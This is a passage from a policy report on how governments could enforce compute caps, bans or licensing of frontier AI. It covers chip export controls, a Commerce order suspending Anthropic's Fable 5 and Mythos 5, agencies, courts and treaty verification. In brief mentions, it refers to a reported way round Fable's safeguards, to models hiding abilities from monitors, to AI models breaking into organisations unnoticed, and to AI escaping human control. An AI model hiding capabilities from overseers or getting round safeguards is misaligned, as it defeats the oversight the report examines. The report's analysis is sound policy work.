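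- begin talks between the United States and China, perhaps by exchanging information about data centres and progress in AI.

None of these measures would stop a training run, so a government that is undecided about caps could adopt them. Barnett accepts that they are less useful to a government that relies on liability or on companies' own safety reports. They would help officials find and monitor hardware but would do little about algorithmic progress, which he considers almost impossible to reverse. That progress would therefore keep making caps less effective even if governments took all of his advice.

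He gives no date, so he cannot show that waiting two years would be too late, and this weakens his case for urgency. But limits on computing power mostly become less effective over time, and a government that waits for clear evidence that time is running out may not get any until it is too late to use them.

### Whether a cap slows the progress that erodes it

The formula assumes that efficiency would grow just as fast under a cap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They changed the components of a small language model one at a time and measured how each change affected the compute it needed. The improvements they tested raised efficiency less than tenfold in total, while Ho and co-authors had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

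Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by showing that the most important improvement works better at larger scale. This improvement was the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one known as the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, their results show that the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM in runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. They extended this trend to the larger runs of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

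If large gains require large runs, a cap would keep developers from getting those gains and might keep researchers from noticing them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only with enough compute to exploit them, so capability stops rising soon after compute does. The paper also suggests, however, that researchers under a lasting limit might learn to use small runs better, as university laboratories already try to do.

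Barnett (2025) is sceptical that caps would have this effect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 improvements found in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Half would have been possible under a legal limit of eight H100s, or of the number of operations used to train GPT-2. But this count treats every improvement alike, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a couple matter far more than the rest. Even so, researchers may not need a huge training run to make an important discovery. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the transformer used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

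The caps under discussion are also rather high for slowing progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most about 10^18 operations and extrapolated the results to around 10^23. Even MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 would let a developer work at that scale, so the evidence does not show that such a cap would slow progress much. A cap on the size of each run also doesn't limit how many experiments a company performs, and developers can improve their data without large runs. In the small models that Patel and Han trained, better data gave a 12-fold gain over six years, compared with 3.7-fold from better models.

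Efficiency could grow much faster if AI systems did the research themselves. Ho expects limited compute to hold such systems back, but he sees roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year once AI has automated the research. At that rate, after about five months a cap of 10^25 would permit what a cap of 10^27 permits now.

### The advantage of the largest runs

Better methods also help developers with the most compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for 4.2 years without a cap, the largest run would use around 850 times as much compute as today's, along with the better methods. By then, a cap of 10^25 operations would allow a model as capable as today's 10^27-operation model, but it would still keep everyone far below what they could have built without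 it.

This is a good defence of both a cap meant to slow the whole industry and a reporting threshold meant to catch the leading models, where new dangers are likely to appear first. It doesn't help much if danger begins at a fixed level of capability. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous after better models exist, although the better ones might help develop a vaccine.

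### Lowering the cap

A regulator could keep the permitted capability constant by dividing the cap each year by g, the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls annually. If g were 3, a cap of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 within five years, and 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in 74 days. If g were 10, the cap would have to fall to 10^20 over the same period, and a single H100 could reach that in three days.

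Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments revisit compute controls periodically and exempt small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. A regulator can do both as long as dangerous models require large clusters. Once they don't, it would have to choose between lowering the cap and keeping the exemption, because a lower cap would cover ordinary hardware, where officials could enforce it only through more intrusive inspection. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

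The research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty are meant to avoid that outcome by reducing g itself. Barnett suggests that officials could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small. However, some could move to a country that did not cooperate, and interviews would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research.

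A legislature could instead decide in advance the smallest cluster it was willing to inspect. If it chose 16 H100s, the regulator could lower a cap of 10^25 about 50-fold before an uninspected cluster could exceed it by running for a year. The cap would reach that level in about three and a half years if g were 3, or 20 months if g were 10.

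## Which public bodies could enforce each option

A limit of 16 H100s has little effect unless someone has the legal power to enter a building and count the chips. Enforcing any of the three options involves five jobs: writing the detailed rule, finding out what companies are doing, ordering a stop, hearing appeals and punishing breaches. Federal agencies already do most of this for aircraft, medicines and banks. No federal statute gives an agency the first three jobs for advanced AI, so the bills in Congress would either give them to an existing department or create a new one.

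### Who would do each job

Controlled development depends most on the people who test models and judge developers' evidence. They could usually earn far more at the companies they check. The FRONTIER Act would give this work to the Commerce Department and the private verifiers it licensed, while the AI Kill Switch Act would rely on the Department of Homeland Security.

A compute cap needs fewer specialists to enforce, because an inspector can compare chip sales, cloud bills and electricity use with what a company has declared. The company in the running example could hardly hide 100,000 chips from its electricity supplier, its cloud provider and Nvidia. Bodies with little experience of AI, such as bank regulators and the state offices that register companies, would have to enforce limits on what a finished agent may access or own.

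Under prohibition, law-abiding companies would stop developing advanced AI, and enforcement would become police work. Investigators would look for secret projects through informants, financial records and unusual hardware purchases. Prosecutors would then have to persuade a jury that the defendants had taken a forbidden risk.

Most entries in the table are powers that a bill would create, or that a legislature could give to a body with related duties.

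| Job | Controlled development | Limits on compute | Limits on networks, money and property | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | Commerce or Homeland Security | Congress, with Commerce or a new department updating the number | Bank and telecoms regulators; state legislatures for property | Congress and a Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Find out what happens | Commerce's testing centre and licensed verifiers | Commerce, cloud companies and energy regulators | Banks, cloud companies and websites | The new department, the FBI and whistleblowers |
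| Order a stop | Secretary of Commerce or Homeland Security, or a judge | Commerce or the new department | A regulator or court, through a bank or network operator | The new department |
| Hear appeals | Federal courts | Federal courts | Federal and state courts | Federal courts |
| Punish breaches | The same departments, with the Justice Department for crimes | Commerce and the Justice Department | Regulators, state attorneys general and victims who sue | The Justice Department |

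### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department has already used an export law to stop two AI models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

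The letter was an *is-informed* requirement, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Commerce uses this tool to tell one company, in confidence and without having to consult the public first, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

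*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of the reason for the order. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could find too. The letter contained no details that would help an outsider decide between the two accounts.

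The order also fit poorly with the rules it cited. One of them concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered people with no such connection, such as a Canadian lawyer. The Commerce Department did not explain which military uses it was concerned about.

Using a model may not even count as exporting it. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who uses Fable receives answers but never sees the weights or source code. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

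Commerce could reply that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it slowly, because a rival can distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules exclude ordinary compiled software from the same category even though an engineer can recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the government's position is at least plausible, since particular answers might contain information needed to make controlled hacking tools. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a separate bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

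The Commerce Department would have had a stronger case if it had restricted only the model weights. But that would have done almost nothing about misuse by customers, who never receive the weights, and it would have shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have been able to fix the problem.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for releasing these and future models. A licensing law might have imposed similar conditions, but Congress would have debated them first.

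No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In a long dispute over export controls on files for 3-D printed guns, the government similarly argued that the challenge no longer mattered because the agency had stopped regulating the files under the challenged rules, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023). An agency can therefore use a doubtful power for a few weeks, get much of what it wanted and withdraw the order before a judge decides whether it had that power.

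OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to, and offered the model only to vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The episode shows that the executive branch can stop a model within hours when the developer cooperates. It is much weaker evidence that export law would work against a company that refused to comply. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. If that is right, export law is a better basis for limiting chips than access to models.

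### Commerce's testing centre

The Commerce Department also houses the office meant to assess what models can do, within its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The office was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn, when the administration started to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

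In May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let officials evaluate models before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre therefore has technical access only while the companies agree to provide it, and it cannot delay a release or make anyone act on its findings.

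Congress gives the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its total annual budget at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Fable and Mythos both listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found.

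The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that committee rules allowed. Renting the chips for the training run in the running example would cost about 70 times that. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million, which seems more realistic for an office that has to keep up with several companies.

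More funding would not solve the centre's lack of influence. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Fable days before Commerce blocked it, but that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

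The administration also told the centre in June to stop publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let publication continue where possible. He pointed out that the centre's reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models, which helped American businesses avoid them (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The ban may not have been total, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

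In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would start working for the president's science and cyber advisers. Some people hope the move will bring the centre more attention and money. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The risk is greater now that the centre publishes so little, because outsiders cannot compare its findings with what officials say about them.

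Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

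The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen if that model was only mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps: developers may decline to take part, the review may be too short to find the risks, and the order provides no new money.

### Homeland Security, the grid and the states

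The Department of Homeland Security's expertise is in protecting networks. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about their own computers, and Executive Order 14409 directs it to do so. CISA has no similar power to make an AI company switch off a model. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would give the department that power, with the first rules due 90 days after enactment.

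CISA would be well suited to handle an incident like the breach at Hugging Face, where the evidence was in network records. Concealing an ability from monitors is also grounds for an order under the bill, but CISA would need Commerce's testers to decide whether a model had done so. The bill requires Homeland Security to consult Commerce, but the value of that consultation would depend on the quality of Commerce's testing.

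Energy regulators could help find large clusters. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity and transmission between states, state commissions regulate most sales to final customers, and regional grid operators balance supply and demand. Together, these bodies know about nearly every site that would draw 100 megawatts from the grid, often years before it opens.

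Grid operators can already have large users disconnected when the grid is close to failing, and a 2025 Texas law requires some big new users to prepare for this. But operators don't know what a data centre's computers will do, and they cannot legally cut off a company's electricity because its model is dangerous. Congress could add an AI emergency to the permitted reasons. Disconnecting a data centre would also cut off every other business that used it, however, and would leave the model's weights intact on the disks. It might have no effect on a company with its own gas-fired generators.

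State governments have more direct control over construction, through land use, water and building permits. They also write the company law that would stop software from owning property. Their power over the models is modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, which is a small sum for a company that spends billions on training. New York's law sets up an oversight office in its financial regulator. An attorney general's lawyers can easily check that a company has published its safety framework, but they would struggle to judge its quality.

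### A new department

Sanders and Casar would give most of these jobs to a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard, its secretary would also adjust the 10^25-operation threshold each year, so the law could account for better algorithms without another vote in Congress.

One argument against keeping the testing centre in the Commerce Department is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with stopping a profitable product. Transformer reports that some House members have discussed moving the centre to another department for this reason. The Department of Energy is one candidate, because it has supercomputers and long experience of keeping nuclear secrets.

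A new department would take time to build. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but only because Congress moved 22 existing agencies into it. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would start with one small testing centre. Slow recruitment would prolong the Sanders bill's pause on advanced AI, so the industry would have a strong reason to lobby for hurried appointments.

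### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU has the clearest legal powers over general-purpose models. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles the investigations, fines and recalls that the AI Act allows. It can demand access to a model through a programming interface, ask for the source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. Companies can challenge its fines at the Court of Justice of the European Union. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on the safety of the largest models. It also has to supervise companies whose engineers and data centres are mostly in the United States.

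Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release and has found vulnerabilities that other agencies missed, but it depends on the companies' consent and cannot order them to do anything. It still has some influence, partly because its chief technology officer advises the prime minister and partly because it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. A British cap or ban would need a new law and a body to enforce it, though the government would already have people who understood the evidence.

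China already controls which models the public may use. Since 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can suspend a service that breaks the rules. These assessments deal largely with political content and the legality of data. The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops and uses only internally, so a secret superintelligence project could fall outside them. The government has many other ways to stop a Chinese company and faces fewer obstacles from courts, but outsiders know little about how well its officials can test whether a model might escape human control.

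### Companies as enforcers

All of these governments would need help from private companies, which have information that officials don't. But these companies often profit from the conduct they would have to report.

The best example is Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Rozenshtein says Amazon was reportedly the partner that told the government about the flaw in Fable. That went against Amazon's own investment, which might make the warning more credible. But a cloud company generally loses money when it reports a customer, and the training run in the running example would bring in about $1.4 billion in rent. Google and Microsoft have a further conflict of interest because they develop AI themselves and would be judging both their own projects and their competitors'.

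Chipmakers know at least the first buyers of their products. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected chip smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and in November it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Nvidia has since said it will make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. When a seller supplies the evidence and also argues for its customers, regulators need an independent check, such as inspections at the customer's site.

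Banks and payment firms tend to refuse too many transactions, because they earn little from each one and can face large penalties for missing a suspicious one. If a rule made them responsible for AI agents' purchases, they might close the accounts of small businesses that used agents lawfully. Network operators would have similar reasons to disconnect too many customers, and they know less about what those customers are doing.

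Auditors depend on the companies they audit. Amodei and Altman have both promoted outside evaluation, but the Associated Press points out that their companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own verifiers. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and pay from a fund that all developers contribute to. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors assigned at random and paid centrally reported pollution much more honestly than those the factories had chosen.

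Insurers can demand precautions and charge risky developers more, and they have good reason to, because they pay when things go wrong. But an insurer that has sold $1 billion of cover loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has little financial reason to care which happens. Premiums are therefore much more useful for common, moderate harms than for the catastrophes that supporters of prohibition fear.

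Victims could also enforce the rules by suing. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would let people sue developers and operators of agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lawsuits don't need a large agency, but victims have to know about the harm before they can sue, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed.

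### Legal limits in the United States

#### Speech

Computer code can count as speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a final decision. Other courts have agreed that code can be speech but have allowed the government to regulate what it does when run.

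No court has settled how this applies to model weights, which people can publish but not read. Legion made a related argument in its lawsuit, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". The emergency-powers statute that authorizes most American sanctions exempts such materials, which is one reason the administration could not simply have used that law instead.

A ban on publishing weights would be easier to challenge than a limit on buying chips, and a ban on publishing research would be easier still. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty would be open to such challenges. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

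#### Authority from Congress

An agency can only use powers that Congress has given it, and since 2024 judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They are especially sceptical when an agency claims a vast new power under an old law. A compute cap therefore needs its own statute. Commerce could not easily use export law to cap a training run by an American company with only American employees and customers, because nothing would leave the country.

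That statute should also say what the government can make companies build. Bernabei and colleagues recall that Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that belonged to a suspect in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. The FBI paid somebody else to break into the phone before a court could decide the dispute. If Congress wants chips that report large training runs, it would be unwise to leave open whether the government can make chipmakers build them.

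#### Federal and state power

Congress can override state AI laws, but the president cannot do so alone, as Representative Ted Lieu's office pointed out after President Trump issued an order against state regulation in December 2025. Congress cannot order state officials to enforce federal law, though the federal government could pay California's inspectors, for example, to count chips. The Supreme Court applied this limit in 1997 when it struck down a federal requirement that local sheriffs check the backgrounds of people buying handguns.

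#### Emergency orders

The Constitution generally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property, except in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize poultry that its inspectors thought was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act rely on similar reasoning to allow an order before the court case. Their weak point is the delay before an independent review of the facts, since two months without its main product could ruin a company even if it eventually won.

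Secrecy makes government decisions harder to challenge. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company, which the president had ordered to sell its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon, had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the danger, so Anthropic could only guess what it had to disprove.

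#### Compensation

The government has to pay when it takes property for public use, but usually not when it forbids a harmful use. When Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, a brewer's buildings lost most of their value, and the Supreme Court decided that the state owed him nothing. In 2015, the Court held that the government had to pay farmers for raisins it made them hand over. A ban on superintelligence would probably be closer to the Kansas ban, particularly as the chips would still be useful for other work, but taking the chips would be closer to taking the raisins. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost the government $3 billion. The Sanders bill avoids this cost by taking assets only from companies that have broken the law, which is a punishment and needs no compensation.

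### Congress and the states after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

Trump will still be president, and he can veto what Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even getting most bills past a Senate filibuster would take four Republicans.

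Executive Order 14409 gives some idea of what Trump would sign. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That wording doesn't stop Congress from creating one or affect powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration seems to object less to stopping a model than to a general law requiring it to do so under set conditions. It may say more early next year, since Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from October to recommend a federal response.

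The narrower bills moved furthest in 2026. The House Science Committee debated and amended the AI Security and Innovation Act in June. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is about electricity prices and permits. It would require FERC to protect other customers from the costs of supplying data centres, but would not require anyone to test a model. The vote exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, though it was procedural and took place in the outgoing Senate.

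The bills that would let officials stop a model are much further from becoming law. The AI Kill Switch Act is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the superintelligence ban is in the House Oversight and Senate Commerce committees. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add checks on AI systems that help build their successors, and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. A stricter bill would please more Democrats, but losing Obernolte would make it harder to win the Republican votes it needs.

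Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge. House leaders have not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. If they succeed, separate committees may keep writing bills that give power to different departments, as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act do.

States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and they gained attorney general's offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. These measures are the closest Americans have come to voting directly for a resource limit, but they limit buildings, and a developer that loses its site in one county can look for a site in another where voters want the jobs.

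## Whether any option can hold across borders

A developer that dislikes American rules can look for a site abroad, and a foreign rival may never have to follow those rules. Controlled development handles this problem best, because a government can impose its tests on anyone who wants to sell to its citizens, as the EU does. A ban on superintelligence does little to protect the country that passes it if another country builds it.

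### When two countries would both hold back

Suppose countries A and B each choose between limiting their most advanced AI work and racing ahead with it. The payoffs are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race even though both would prefer that neither did. Signing an agreement doesn't help if each can gain by secretly breaking it.

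It can help if cheating is visible. Suppose B sometimes catches A early enough to restart its own programme, leaving both with the 1 they would get from an open race. If B's chance of catching A is p, cheating gives A an average of

5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

Keeping the agreement gives A a payoff of 3, which is more than it can expect from cheating if p, the chance of being caught, is above 50%. Inspectors would therefore not have to catch every violation. But if A valued a secret lead in superintelligence at 20 instead of 5, p would have to be above 89%.

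B also has to catch A in time. The example run would occupy 100,000 chips for 290 days, so an inspector who came every three months would visit at least three times before it finished. With 300,000 chips, the same run would take a little over three months, and an inspector who came twice a year could miss it.

The payoffs depend on how dangerous each government believes the technology is. If A fears losing control of its own system, it might value racing alone at 2. It would then prefer to hold back as long as B did, and with these numbers it should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections would mainly reassure A that B was holding back. If ControlAI is right that superintelligence would not strengthen the country that built it, there is no reason to race.

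Evidence of danger could help an agreement as much as better inspections could, but it has to persuade both governments. If it persuades only one government, the other will still race, and the first will expect this and race too.

### American chip controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the closest thing to an international resource limit that any government has tried to enforce.

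President Trump loosened US export controls on chips in December 2025 by letting Nvidia sell its H200, which computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that companies had asked for 3.4 million. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the Commerce Department records on 19 November. If one developer could link all the licensed chips, it could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about 33 days.

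Far fewer chips reached China than the 272,000 the Trump administration cleared. None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October and has since stopped shipping them. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that revenue represents about 80,000 chips. But China's government did not allow the purchases until the middle of the year, so American enforcement explains only part of the shortfall.

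The licences also show how easily a government's other aims can weaken a limit. The United States takes 25% of the revenue from these sales, which gives it a financial reason to approve them. The Commerce Department let Tencent buy 150,000 chips even though the company had been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since January 2025.

Smugglers avoid licences altogether. The Megaspeed smuggling case went to the Justice Department about a year before the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November. In that year, anyone with 100,000 smuggled chips could have completed the run described in the example.

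#### Renting what a company cannot buy

A Chinese company could also get around the controls by renting chips in another country. In October 2023 Commerce barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

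The US Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule requires a licence to supply these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that a data centre already serving such customers has 90 days to get a licence or may face restrictions on future chips.

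The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with, so a chip doesn't score higher just because it uses shorter numbers. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations.

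Unlike the customer checks in Romney's 2024 bill, the rule also covers a Chinese developer's American subsidiary, because coverage depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership and treat a refusal to explain as a warning sign. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

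A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of 100 data centres. The rule counts centres' chips together if the centres share computing work, so Commerce could argue that the developer had linked them. But each owner might see only its own 700 chips. Training a model across so many sites would be slow, but running copies of a finished model would be much easier because the copies need not exchange much data.

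The rule may also be vulnerable in court. Commerce claims that the 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, but this claim, like the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, conflicts with its earlier position on cloud computing. Commerce had also supported the bill to extend its powers to remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

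#### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon put more of this into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence package. Both chambers still had to pass the package, which they have done every year for half a century.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, and restrict remote access to them. Eastland reports that the ban on sales would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised bill's ban as permanent. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill, as introduced in the House, would also have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution. The president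 could have vetoed the resolution.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported AI chips be tracked, either by location or by inventory. Nvidia and other companies had argued that such tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. Three days before the agreement on the bills, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its software for locating chips. This suggests that companies can do more than they admit when they expect a law to require it. The third bill, the MATCH Act, would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

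#### A limit aimed at a rival

Large, visible sellers mostly have to obey chip controls. Nvidia and AMD applied for licences, and their Chinese customers got permission for about a quarter of the chips they wanted. Enforcement was much worse once chips had passed to companies abroad, and the US Commerce Department took three years to write a clear rule on chip rentals. A cap meant for safety would face the same problems with resale and rental.

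A shared cap would create different incentives from American controls. Those controls are meant to keep China behind, so Beijing has little reason to help enforce them and good reason to develop its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks the companies are probably many years behind. If they catch up, the United States will lose much of its power to limit their compute.

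If a cap applied equally to the United States and China, China would get a limit on American developers in return for opening its records. Chip controls leave American companies free to train models of any size, so they offer no evidence that the United States would accept such a limit on its own companies when it was ahead.

### Checking another country's computers

Under a shared cap, Beijing would not accept an American official's word that no secret training run was under way. Barnett describes the checks that MIRI's draft agreement would need, which start at the factories where chips are made.

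#### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Inspectors would record each advanced chip as it left the factory and follow it to its buyer. This is fairly practical because the supply chain is so concentrated. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially smuggled ones. If the world had ten million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 100,000 chips, enough for the run used as an example throughout this report.

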